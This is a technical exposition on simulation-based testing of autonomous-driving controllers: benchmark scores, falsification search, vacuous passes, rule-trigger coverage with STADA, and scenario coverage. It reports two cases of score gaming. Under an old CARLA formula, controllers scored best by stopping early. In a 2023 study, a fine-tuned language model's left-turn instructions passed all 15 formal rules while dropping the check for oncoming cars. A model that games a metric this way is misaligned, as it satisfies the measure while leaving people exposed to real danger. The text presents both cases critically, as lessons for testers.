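Under the old formula, this controller would score highest by stopping three-quarters of the way along. Competitors were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software, so CARLA changed the formula. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the problem is worst on long routes, where infractions accumulate. The new formula removes this incentive, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

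*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Bench2Drive the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario, and it reports a success rate as well as a driving score. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), a route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100. One infraction is enough to fail, so the success rate is closer to a monitor's verdict than the driving score is. It still does not identify the broken rule, and it treats a minor infraction and a fatal collision alike. Bench2Drive also reports success separately for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, according to *BLUE* (2026). These separate rates show the kind of situation in which a controller failed but not the rule it broke, since a vehicle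 can fail an overtaking route by hitting a car or by running a red light.

Driving score and success rate can also rank controllers differently. *WZPlanner* (2026) compared four controllers in road works, over 76 scenarios in three kinds of weather, and the controller with the highest driving score did not have the highest success rate.

Small changes in the scoring procedure also affect results. The controller Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.89 if slow driving counts as an infraction and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own protocol, which reports speed separately and allows more time. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a worse problem in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which contained programming errors and rewarded standing still. Across eight models, the score correlated with time spent stationary at r = 0.97. Their corrected version reduced the correlation to 0.06.

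CARLA keeps much of the detail that the single score loses. After each route, the leaderboard software writes a file that lists every infraction by type, with details such as where the vehicle ran a red light. A developer who publishes these files with the score gives readers something close to a set of verdicts. However, the files list only the infractions that CARLA checks for, and these do not include following too closely, so a vehicle could tailgate for the whole route and score 100.

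### Searching for a drive that fails

A tester who samples scenarios at random may run thousands of uneventful drives. Falsification uses the results of earlier drives to look for a failure:

1. **Sample.** Choose a value for every open parameter in the scenario.
2. **Simulate.** Run the concrete scenario with the controller driving the ego vehicle, and record the trace.
3. **Score.** Compute how far the trace is from violating the specification. If it violates the specification, save the parameters and the trace as a counterexample.
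4. **Choose the next sample.** Use the scores so far to pick new values that seem likely to score worse, and return to step 2 until the time or the number of runs is used up.

Suppose that in the intersection example the ego vehicle clears the other car by 4 metres when that car approaches at 7 metres per second, by 2.5 metres at 8, and by 1 metre at 9. All three drives pass, so a pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish them, but the shrinking clearance suggests testing 10 metres per second.

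A search for crashes needs scores that change as a drive gets closer to one. Chang and colleagues score a collision by the kinetic energy involved, so every drive without a collision scores zero, whether the car misses by ten centimetres or fifty metres. This rule alone therefore cannot guide the search towards a crash. Their rules on clearance and time to collision can help because their scores change as vehicles get closer. Similarly, the distance term they added to the drivable-area rule makes its score vary with distance when a car is already off the road.

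Searching also becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. Six parameters with ten values each give a million combinations, and simulating them all at 20 seconds each would take about 230 days on one machine. A guided search tries far fewer, but with more parameters, a few dozen drives provide less information about how each parameter affects the score.

Discrete events make searching harder even when there are few parameters. If the ego vehicle arrives a tenth of a second earlier, it may get through before the lights change and never meet the other car. The score then jumps, and a failure on one side of the jump can't be predicted from drives on the other. Some choices also have no natural order. The Scenic example picks one intersection from a list, and a bad result at the fifth is little help in predicting the result at the sixth.

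A search that controls other vehicles may also find collisions that no driver could have avoided. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that a planner's failure is meaningful only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it. They write the scenario itself as an STL formula. Their software first computes a dangerous manoeuvre by another vehicle, such as cutting in, against an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted. It then holds that manoeuvre fixed and computes a response for the ego vehicle, which in one cut-in was to brake at 2.8 m/s². Learned planners failed more often in these edited scenes than in the originals, even though the edited scenes come with a workable response.

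### Two driving agents under falsification

Chang and colleagues used their benchmark, ScenicRules, to apply falsification to two driving agents. One was a rule-based planner that followed a given path, and the other was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. They ran all the simulations in MetaDrive, using 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios, which they had reconstructed from collision reports published by the California Department of Motor Vehicles.

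The search drew 30 samples for each scenario. It used a multi-armed bandit method, which divides the samples between options that have already produced bad drives and options it has rarely tried. Each sample takes about 20 seconds, so testing one agent on all 227 scenarios takes around 38 hours if the samples run one after another.

The next table gives the share of drives that were counterexamples and the average error value. The error value is the priority-weighted sum of broken rules, which Chang and colleagues scaled here so that 0 means the drive broke no rules and 1 means it broke every rule. "Vulnerable road users" are people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

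| Scenarios | Agent | Counterexamples | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, no vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
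| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

A drive is a counterexample if it breaks any one of the rules, which include clearance, lane centring and passenger comfort, so these shares are not crash rates. Lane centring and comfort have no natural pass mark, so the count also depends on the limits chosen for them. The low average error values on the common scenarios suggest that many of the counterexamples broke only low-priority rules. The search was also designed to find bad drives, so the shares do not estimate how often either agent would break a rule in ordinary traffic.

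Counterexample shares and average error values can lead to different conclusions about how well the agents drive. On common scenarios without vulnerable road users, the learned policy's counterexample share was 20 percentage points higher than the planner's, but their average error values were almost equal. On near-accident scenarios without vulnerable road users, the shares were within three points of each other, but the planner's average error value was nearly twice the policy's.

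The individual drives are more informative than either average. In one scenario, the ego vehicle goes straight across an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. With some parameter values, the ego vehicle failed to yield and hit the other car. With others, it swerved and avoided the collision but ended up outside the drivable area and on the wrong side of the road. An engineer would probably fix these failures differently, and the list of violated rules shows which one occurred.

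The experiment is good evidence that the benchmark can expose failures, but weaker evidence about learned driving in general, because neither agent was advanced. Chang and colleagues leave more advanced agents to future work.

### Checking driving instructions written by a language model

Formal rules can also supply a training signal. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked the language model Llama2-7B for the steps of a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light. The controller was a small state machine that software built from the answer. It moves from step to step depending on conditions like "car from left" and issues one of four actions: stop, turn left, turn right or go straight.

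The team then built abstract models of traffic situations by hand. The model of an intersection records which combinations of lights, cars and pedestrians can occur and which can follow which. It leaves out distances, speeds and braking. A model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states, combined each controller with the model and checked the result against 15 rules in temporal logic. For each pair of answers to the same task, the one whose controller satisfied more rules became the preferred example. The share of satisfied rules rose from 60% to 90% after training on about 3,000 such pairs.

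The model checker found errors that a reader could easily miss. In the original right-turn controller, the vehicle checked for a car from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. If a car appeared from the left during the pedestrian check, the vehicle turned in front of it. The controller from the fine-tuned model checked both conditions together and passed model checking.

The researchers also ran each controller several times in CARLA and reported, for five of the 15 rules, the share of recorded runs that satisfied the rule. Fine-tuning raised this share for all five. The 60% and 90% from model checking are instead shares of rules that hold in every sequence the abstract model allows. The simulator supplied the facts about lights and traffic, so these runs did not test whether a camera system would have seen the car from the left.

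A result of 90% means that a controller satisfied an average of 13.5 of the 15 rules, not that the vehicle drives lawfully 90% of the time. All the rules count equally, and a rule about stop signs can count as satisfied where there is no stop sign. Some rules are also weak. One requires the vehicle to stop eventually if there is a pedestrian, so a vehicle that drives past the pedestrian and stops a minute later satisfies it. The check also assumes that every action succeeds, so a vehicle told to stop is treated as having stopped.

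A left-turn example in the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong when the number of satisfied rules becomes the training target. Before fine-tuning, the steps were to wait for a green left-turn light and then for oncoming traffic to clear, and the controller broke one rule. After fine-tuning, the steps were to stop if the left-turn light is not green and to turn if it is. Yang and colleagues report that this version passed all 15 rules, although it no longer checks for oncoming cars. Skipping that check is probably legal with a protected green arrow, but a careful driver would still look. The rules about turning left across oncoming cars apply only when the arrow is not green, so they do not cover this case.

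### The case for simulation

A monitor takes only a trace as input and a simulator takes only driving commands, so a tester can examine a steering network with 250,000 parameters or a model with billions in the same way, without access to the weights. Proof is much more sensitive to network size. Ghalan and colleagues worked with a small network that they had trained to imitate a larger one, because bound propagation takes more computation as the network grows. Reachability analysis computes every state that a vehicle and its controller can get into, and Zapridou and colleagues consider it inapplicable to control problems of industrial scale.

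Simulation also tests the whole control loop. If a network detects a pedestrian late, the trace records the late braking and its consequences. Yang and colleagues use abstract models that leave out most of these steps. They prove that if a model includes every change that can occur in the real system, a controller that passes the model checker will also meet its specifications in operation. They suggest using recorded runs to check whether a model is complete. A violation in CARLA by a controller that had passed the model checker would show that the model was incomplete.

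In simulation, a tester can repeat a dangerous scene, such as a fallen scooter rider, many times without injuring anyone. Ghalan and colleagues warn that CARLA does not repeat runs exactly by default, because its game engine is designed for smooth graphics rather than reproducibility. Exact repetition requires synchronous mode, fixed time steps and fixed random seeds. CARLA can also play back a recorded drive, but this does not test whether the controller would drive the same way again. *WZPlanner* sensibly repeated a run with the same seed if the simulator failed, but kept every run that ended because of the driving. Simulator speed can also limit how much data is available, as in the CARLA experiments in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), where the simulator ran in real time.

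Simulated drives provide the strongest evidence when a controller fails. A claim such as "this controller always keeps its distance in this scenario" covers every combination of parameters, so a single drive that breaks the rule refutes it within the simulator. In the 2022 study, some CARLA drives refuted claims of this kind for two lane-keeping networks by violating the specification. Such a refutation holds even if the drive was unlikely, the tester searched for it, or it never happens again, provided that the formula is correct and the controller should have been able to handle the situation. Engineers can then use the counterexample to improve the controller, as Zapridou and colleagues did when they changed the gains of their cruise control. After Zeng and colleagues trained a learned planner further on their generated scenarios, it failed less often in critical situations.

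## Whether the tests trigger the rules

A drive violates a rule of the form "always, if A then B" only if A holds at some step and B does not. A drive in which A never holds therefore passes without the rule ever applying, which is called a vacuous pass.

### High scores for untested rules

Suppose the rule is "if the vehicle ahead is within 10 metres, drive below 5 metres per second". In one simulated drive, the vehicle ahead is always 60 metres away and the ego vehicle travels at 12 metres per second. The precondition scores 10 − 60 = −50, and the requirement scores 5 − 12 = −7. The rule's score is the larger of the negated precondition score, 50, and the requirement score, −7. The drive therefore passes with a robustness score of +50, although it never tested whether the controller slows down when it gets close to another vehicle.

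In a second drive, the ego vehicle stays 8 metres behind the other vehicle at 3 metres per second. It obeys the rule throughout, and its robustness score is +2. If a tester averages the scores over many drives, drives that never triggered the rule can easily dominate the average.

A falsification search can sometimes correct for tests that don't trigger a rule. As the gap shrinks from 60 metres to 30, the score falls from 50 to 20, so a search for low scores moves towards drives in which the rule applies. The score doesn't guide the search in this way if the precondition is that an emergency vehicle has its lights on.

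*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a simple way to detect a vacuous pass. The tester replaces "always, if A then B" with "always not A" and checks the same drive again. If the drive satisfies the new formula, A never held, so the pass was vacuous. The second check has to cover the same period as the rule. If a rule applies only during the first five seconds, a vehicle that comes close in the eighth second does not trigger it. The paper concludes that there is no point in treating a vacuous drive as a useful test. That is right for the rule in question, but the same drive may be a good test of another rule, such as the speed limit.

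A formula can also contain a part that never affects whether a drive satisfies it. The paper's example requires that, within ten seconds, the speed either exceeds 100 or reaches a point from which it exceeds 80 within another ten seconds. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first option is redundant. More simulation cannot fix this, so the engineer has to rewrite the formula.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" for this problem to work on model checking by Beer and colleagues in 2001, and reports that commercial model checkers now routinely look for it. If a rule is never triggered in model checking, its precondition is impossible in the model, but in simulation the tester may only have chosen drives that didn't meet the precondition.

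Sometimes no drive in the simulator can trigger the rule being tested. *LawBreaker* (2022), which describes a tool for finding violations of traffic law, classified 60 Chinese traffic rules. The tool's language could express 57 of them, including all 12 highway rules, but existing simulators could test only 24, none of them highway rules. The maps had no railway tracks, so any controller would pass a rule about crossing them.

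Some untriggered rules are not a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not worry about all the vacuous results their tools find. A rule about railway crossings is irrelevant to a vehicle whose ODD contains none, but an untriggered pedestrian rule is a serious gap in the testing of a city vehicle. Someone who knows the vehicle's intended use therefore has to review the untriggered rules.

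### Pass rates and trigger counts

A pass rate should come with the number of drives in which the rule's precondition held. The following table shows an invented set of 200 drives.

| Rule | Drives in which the precondition held | Drives with a violation | Pass rate over all drives | Pass rate where the precondition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the speed limit | 200 | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| Give way to a pedestrian at a crossing | 8 | 2 | 99% | 75% |
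| Give way to an emergency vehicle | 0 | 0 | 100% | none |

The emergency-vehicle rule has the highest overall pass rate, but the tests provide no evidence that the vehicle follows it. The pedestrian rule has an overall pass rate of 99%, but the vehicle failed to give way in a quarter of the drives that tested the rule. The conditional pass rate, which counts only the drives that tested the rule, is 75%. It should be reported as "6 of 8", because 75% of 800 drives would be much stronger evidence.

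The conditional pass rate can also mislead a developer who is comparing controllers, because a controller's driving affects how often a rule applies. For example, two controllers might each make 200 drives under the 10-metre rule. The first keeps a long gap and comes within 10 metres in only five drives, when another car cuts in, and it is too fast in two of them. The second follows closely in 100 drives and is too fast in 20 of them. The second has the higher conditional pass rate, 80% against 60%, even though it broke the rule ten times as often. The overall pass rates, 99% for the first and 90% for the second, give a more sensible ranking. A reader needs both rates and the number of drives in which the rule applied.

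### Different ways to trigger the same rule

A precondition with several parts can come true in several ways, and a controller may handle some but not others. Software testers have long faced the same problem with compound conditions in programs. Suppose a program should act only if X and Y are both true. Testing it once with both true and once with both false produces each outcome, but a faulty program that ignored Y would pass both tests. Testing every combination would catch the fault, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition.

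Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a less demanding criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can independently change the outcome. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) explains that three of the four combinations are enough for "X and Y": both true, only X true, and only Y true. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) says that the aviation guidance DO-178B requires this coverage for level A software, its most critical class. The tutorial presents coverage as a way to decide when to stop testing, since nobody had found an objective measure of software quality.

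For a steering network, test coverage is better measured over the conditions in the driving rules than over the program's code. Code coverage is of little use because the program runs the same layers for every image, so a single image may execute all of the code.

*Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (Whalen, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) had already adapted MC/DC from program code to temporal-logic requirements, using an aircraft's flight guidance system as an example. One requirement was that certain cues must appear on the display when the autopilot is engaged. A test that leaves the autopilot off satisfies this requirement but is useless for checking it. The paper's stricter criterion requires, for each condition in the formula, a test in which that condition decides the result. For "eventually (a or b)", a run in which a comes true at step 2 and b at step 5 covers only a.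 Covering b requires another run, in which b comes true first.

### How STADA builds tests from a precondition

Saha and colleagues built STADA to do something similar for driving rules. The tool takes the precondition of an LTLf rule, works out the distinct ways it can become true, and tries to generate a drive in CARLA for each.

Saha and colleagues' rule on following another vehicle, for example, has a precondition that describes the moment when following begins. It covers two steps. At the second, the ego vehicle is in the same lane as a moving vehicle, behind it and too close to it. At the first, at least one of those three conditions is false, which leaves seven of the eight combinations of true and false. Saha and colleagues call each of the seven a configuration, and judge four of them physically possible. In one, the ego vehicle is already behind the other vehicle in its lane and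 closes the gap. In another, it is already too close and changes into the other vehicle's lane.

STADA finds the configurations by rewriting the formula. It replaces each "A or B" with three cases: only A, only B, and both. It then turns each case into a relational graph, with a node for each road user or piece of road and labelled links between them. Each label combines a relation with a time. For the bicycle rule, the ego vehicle is "behind" the bicycle initially and "in front" of it eventually.

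The tester also limits the number of vehicles and other objects. If the limit is two vehicles, the condition "a vehicle to the left or behind" can be met by one on the left, one behind, or one in each place. STADA tries the possible assignments, discards contradictions such as a vehicle both ahead of and behind another at the same moment, and removes duplicates.

For each remaining graph, STADA generates a Scenic program for the starting scene. For example, the relation "near" becomes a distance of 10 to 16 metres. It then searches for end points that fit the graph, such as a place beyond the bicycle, and widens the search area if it finds none. Among the short routes to an end point, it chooses those that differ most from the routes it has already selected.

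During the simulation, STADA also slows down vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle and speeds up those behind it, so that they stay close enough to trigger the rule. This makes the tests efficient, but it means the share of drives that trigger a rule does not measure how often the situation arises in ordinary traffic. The ego vehicle receives only a route, and the controller under test decides how to follow it. Afterwards, a program converts the drive into scene graphs and checks whether the precondition held.

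Saha and colleagues measured coverage in three ways:

- the finest measure is the share of feasible configurations that the drives reached;
- the middle measure counts configurations in which exactly one condition changes between the two steps, which they compare to MC/DC because it isolates the effect of each condition;
- the coarsest measure asks only whether the drives reached at least one configuration of each rule.

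### What STADA's drives reached

The researchers used eight preconditions based on Virginia traffic law, plus a relaxed version of one of them. They tested two learned agents, TransFuser++ and InterFuser, which had done well on CARLA's leaderboards and had public code and weights. All the drives were in one town at noon in clear weather, so the results do not cover rain, darkness or other road layouts. STADA generated two starting scenes for each of 20 graphs and two sets of paths for each scene, which gave 80 simulations.

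The researchers compared STADA with three other methods. Two placed vehicles at random, one with the same number of vehicles as STADA and the other with ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, used a language model to write a Scenic program from a description of the rule. In each cell of the following table, the first number is for TransFuser++ and the second is for InterFuser.

| Method | Feasible configurations reached (of 15) | One-change configurations reached (of 13) | Preconditions reached at least once (of 9) |
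|---|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 / 12 | 11 / 11 | 7 / 7 |
| Random traffic, ten times the vehicles | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Ordinary random traffic | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| ScenicNL | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

STADA overtook the final result of the heavier random traffic within about 10 to 12 simulations. This is expected, since STADA aims at the rules' preconditions and random traffic does not. The poor absolute result for ordinary random traffic matters more. It triggered only the rule on following a moving vehicle and a rule on entering an intersection. A developer who ran those 80 drives and checked all eight original rules would have recorded passes on the other six, however the controller behaved.

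Adding vehicles helped only partly, because most intersections in CARLA have traffic lights, so a randomly placed vehicle rarely meets a stop sign, and a crowded road can leave no room to change lanes. The ScenicNL result is weak evidence about language models in general, because Saha and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and prompted it once per rule. Only three of the eight programs compiled, and the 44 simulations expected from the other five counted as empty.

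### Configurations that STADA missed

STADA missed three of the 15 feasible configurations, for different reasons. One was exact simultaneous arrival at an intersection, which STADA reached only in a relaxed version that uses "eventually". Both versions count towards the 15, so one of the 12 successes is a relaxed form of a miss. Without the relaxed version, STADA's result is 11 of 14 (79%) instead of 12 of 15 (80%).

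STADA also missed one configuration for following an emergency vehicle. It reached all three configurations in which a single condition changes, so the missing one must have needed at least two conditions to change in the same step. More simulations might reach it, since coverage was still rising slowly towards the end.

The last situation the tests failed to trigger was overtaking in the opposing lane. STADA generated paths that used that lane, but the agents had not been trained to overtake this way and did not do so. Both agents tend to stay behind whatever is in front of them, so even overtaking a bicycle was difficult to trigger, and only STADA triggered it.

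Coverage therefore depends on the controller as well as the test generator. A tester can put a slow vehicle in front of the ego vehicle, but cannot make the ego vehicle overtake without taking over from the controller under test. The same limit applies to any rule whose precondition includes a manoeuvre by the ego vehicle. A controller that overtakes more readily might trigger the opposing-lane rule in the same scenes, so a developer should measure coverage again after retraining. In this experiment the two agents had equal coverage, which Saha and colleagues attribute to their similar ability to follow the suggested paths.

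Four simulations per agent are weak evidence that a controller never overtakes, so one that did not overtake in them should not be counted as passing the opposing-lane rule. A broken-down van blocking the lane might make it overtake where a slow car did not. The developer could start a simulation with the ego vehicle already in the opposing lane, which would at least test how the controller gets out of it. Otherwise the result should be recorded as "not triggered", and any claim about the vehicle should exclude overtaking or rely on another component to prevent it.

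### Triggered rules and correct behaviour

Testers can check whether a controller obeys a rule only once a drive meets the rule's precondition. Saha and colleagues report how often their drives met preconditions, but not how often the two agents then obeyed the rules. Their illustration of the bicycle rule shows a drive in which the ego vehicle passes too close. That drive counts fully towards coverage even though it violates the rule.

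There is also some evidence that triggering every rule does not make a set of tests good at finding faults. Staats, Whalen and colleagues studied this in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, a later evaluation with the same main title as the 2006 paper. They inserted 600 single faults into each of four avionics systems. They generated tests that triggered the precondition of every requirement, and others that met the stricter criterion, under which each condition must decide the result. They compared both with random tests of about the same total length. The table gives the average share of faults each kind of test found.

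| System | Every precondition triggered | Random tests of that length | Every condition decisive | Random tests of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWM 1 | 78.6% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 81.6% |
| DWM 2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Latctl Batch | 59.0% | 62.1% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| Vertmax Batch | 46.9% | 42.5% | 81.5% | 72.2% |

Tests that only triggered the preconditions did worse than random tests on three of the four systems, though sometimes by very little. The stricter tests did better than random tests on three. Staats and colleagues blame the poor results on automatic generators, which tend to produce the simplest test that meets a criterion and leave most inputs at their default values. The percentages do not apply to driving, because the systems were conventional avionics programs with artificial faults and STADA deliberately varies its scenes and paths. The warning about minimal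 tests still applies, because STADA also counts a configuration as covered after one drive.

A relational graph records that the ego vehicle is behind the bicycle and later in front of it, but not whether it passes at 5 metres per second or 15. Four simulations cannot explore the range of possible speeds and timings. A sensible next step would be to use STADA to reach each configuration and then run a falsification search over the speeds and timings within it.

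*LawBreaker* already combines formulas and search in a related way, but it enumerates the ways to break a rule instead of the ways to trigger it. For "always, if (a or b) then c", it looks for one drive in which a holds without c and another in which b holds without c. It searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising scenarios. For a rule about yellow lights, the two targets are a vehicle that fails to stop when it safely could and one that fails to move on after reaching the stop line. A drive that hits either target has triggered the rule and broken it, so the result cannot be vacuous. If the search finds nothing, the controller may have obeyed the rule every time or the search may never have triggered it, so the tester still needs to count how often the rule was triggered.

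None of these methods creates a test for a rule that nobody wrote. The eight preconditions in the STADA experiment do not mention a person lying in the road, so the tool could reach full coverage on all three measures without staging the case of the fallen scooter rider. Whalen and colleagues pointed out that tests of program code can similarly execute every line and still miss a function that the programmer forgot to include.

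## How much of the operating domain the scenarios cover

The STADA drives triggered most of the rules, but in a single town and a single kind of weather. Scenario coverage measures how much of a wider range of situations, such as a vehicle's whole ODD, a set of tests reaches:

scenario coverage = situations the tests reached / situations in the declared set.

The same drives can have a coverage of 100% or almost zero, depending on the declared set they are measured against. Readers therefore need to know that set to interpret a coverage figure.

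### Choosing what to count

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in the ODD. Nobody can list all of those, so the researchers measure coverage against a fixed list of 95 types of conflict, such as running off the road or turning across another vehicle's path. The list comes from SHRP2, a study that recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars. Annotators marked the conflicts in clips of real driving, each about ten seconds long, and the researchers trained models to label many more clips. A developer can use the labels to find conflicts that are rare or absent in its data. But the list describes situations in which human drivers get into trouble, and a learned controller may also fail where most people would not.

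A parameter grid is another kind of declared set. For the hesitating pedestrian in the Scenic example, a tester might divide the delay of 7 to 15 seconds into one-second intervals and the hesitation of 1 to 3 seconds into half-second intervals. This gives 8 × 4 = 32 cells, which 32 drives can cover with one drive per cell. If the tester then halves both intervals, the grid has 128 cells and the same drives cover 25%. One way to avoid this dependence on interval size is to measure dispersion, the size of the largest gap between tested values. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* describes a tool called Paracosm that does this for continuous quantities.

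Coverage can fall as tests improve. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, placed simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road and ended each test as soon as one stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians with more elaborate decision-making caused such encounters more often. When there were only a few pedestrians, these tests ended earlier, generated fewer situations and had lower coverage. The set-up was very simple, but the result shows why trying only to raise coverage may lead to worse tests.

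### Combinations of conditions

The simplest way to measure coverage of an ODD is to list its attributes, such as road type, weather and light, and check that every value occurs in at least one drive. This can miss a failure that depends on two conditions together. Suppose a single controller behaved like the two steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues, and coped with fog on the highway but not on the arterial road. A tester who drove it on the highway in fog and on the arterial road in clear weather would cover both road types and both kinds of weather but miss the failure.

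Testing every combination would avoid this, but ten attributes with five values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations,

which would take more than six years on one machine at 20 seconds per drive. Some combinations are also impossible, and the tester has to remove them from the declared set, or coverage can never reach 100%.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one drive. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 value pairs. Each drive covers 45 of these, so at least 25 drives are necessary. The following method needs only 45 drives.

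1. Number the values of each attribute from 0 to 4, and split the attributes into two groups of five. Within each group, number the positions k = 0 to 4.
2. For every choice of x and y from 0 to 4, run a drive in which the attribute at position k of each group takes the remainder of x + k·y after division by 5. These 25 drives produce all the value pairs, except that attributes at the same position in the two groups always have equal values.
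3. Run 20 more drives in which the whole first group takes one value and the whole second group takes a different one. These supply the missing pairs.

The 45 drives take 15 minutes at 20 seconds each. The next table gives their coverage of four different declared sets.

| Declared set | Size | Coverage by the 45 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 50 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 1,125 | 100% |
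| Triples of values | 15,000 | at most 36% |
| Complete combinations | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Pairwise tests are efficient if most failures depend on one or two conditions, but they may miss a failure that occurs only at night, on a wet road, with a pedestrian in dark clothing.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, count pairs because they expect many driving failures to come from a combination of context and behaviour. They then take a weighted sum of single-value and pairwise coverage. This sum can rank two sets of tests, but it does not give the share of values or pairs covered, so readers also need the separate figures.

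### Full coverage in ScenicRules

The scenario generator in ScenicRules allows over a million combinations of road-user type, manoeuvre and position with up to three other road users. Chang and colleagues chose 100 scenarios for each of two set-ups. The larger set-up, with two other vehicles and a pedestrian alongside the ego vehicle, has 3,232 feasible combinations.

The researchers wrote each combination as a short code. In their example, [3, A, 1, C, 2] means the ego vehicle turns right (3), one vehicle is ahead of it (A) and goes straight (1), and another is in the faster lane (C) and turns left (2). Adding a pedestrian lengthens the code to seven positions. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ. The order in which the other road users are listed has no meaning, so the researchers tried every order and took the smallest distance. They selected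 scenarios one at a time, always adding the one farthest from those already chosen.

The selection contains 100 of the 3,232 scenarios (3.1%). Every unselected scenario is within a Hamming distance of 2 of a selected one. The selection includes every listed manoeuvre of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles, every relative position, and every combination of position and manoeuvre.

That is an efficient selection for so few scenarios, but a distance of 2 can separate very different situations, because Hamming distance gives every change the same weight, whether or not it matters to the driver. For example, two changes are enough to replace a car ahead that is going straight with an oncoming car that turns left. The ego vehicle could follow the first car but might have to brake hard for the second.

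The method comes from machine learning, where researchers look for a small part of a dataset that trains a model about as well as the whole. For testing, the equivalent would be to check whether the 100 scenarios expose the same kinds of failure as all 3,232. Similar codes are only indirect evidence of this, because a controller may behave quite differently in two scenarios whose codes are close.

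The codes also leave out speed, distance, weather, light, traffic signals and the shape of the road. Chang and colleagues vary some of these elsewhere, for example by drawing speeds from a range each time they run a scenario. The only road users listed are cars and pedestrians, so a cyclist or a fallen tree cannot appear in a code. The researchers say these common scenarios do not capture extreme cases, such as a vehicle ahead braking with maximum force, so they added the 27 near-accident scenarios. The figure of 100% is correct for the listed manoeuvres and positions, but it does not mean the scenarios cover 100% of city driving.

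### Comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic

A tester can also compare simulated scenes with recordings of real roads. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* turns each scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links record who follows, leads, drives beside or faces whom. The researchers defined 18 typical patterns by hand, such as a line of vehicles at an intersection. They searched for them in 2,050 simulated CARLA scenes and 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in six American cities.

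The study reports an overall "node coverage" of 62%, which appears to mean that 62% of the road users belonged to at least one of the patterns. If so, the other 38% were in arrangements missing from the list of patterns, and the figure measures how complete that list is more than how much the tests cover.

The comparison between the two datasets is more useful to a tester.

| Pattern | Share of Argoverse 2 scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
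|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out (a vehicle moves out of the lane) at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Following and overtaking in the same scene | 15.2% | 1.8% |

Even where a pattern occurred in both datasets, the speeds could differ, which a count of patterns alone would not show. In scenes with a vehicle ahead and another alongside, very few neighbouring vehicles in the CARLA traffic travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second, a common range in the recordings.

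Real recordings are also an incomplete standard. A dataset from six cities cannot represent every operational design domain, and it may contain few of the dangerous events that a safety test needs. A good test set should therefore include the situations in the recordings but need not match their frequencies.

### The limits of CARLA and the limits of CARLA tests

The researchers filled six simulated towns in CARLA with 20 to 60 vehicles each and let a script vary their speeds, following distances and lane changes. They attribute the near absence of cut-outs at intersections to this rather random way of generating traffic. A tester who wanted more cut-outs could stage them deliberately in CARLA.

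The version of CARLA also affects what a tester can run. The graph study used version 0.9.15. Version 0.10.0 already existed when the project began, but it offered only two maps and a mine site. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) also builds on 0.9.15, which includes Town13, a map of about 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. The first release of CARLA had only 4.3 kilometres of road, but with Town13 the amount of road is no longer the main limit.

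The standard scenarios limit coverage more than the CARLA simulator itself does. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, a parked vehicle that blocks part of the lane always stands in the same position. Only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. Pedestrians appear only when they have a part in the scenario, so a controller might learn that any pedestrian is about to step into the road. Obstacles always leave a way past, so a controller never has to wait in front of a blocked road. CARLA could already represent most of the alternatives, but the standard tests did not include them.

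The standard CARLA release lacks some content, such as animals, and Fail2Drive added 17 kinds of animal in a modified build. Stop signs are uncommon in CARLA, so a tester who wants to cover them has to choose routes that include them.

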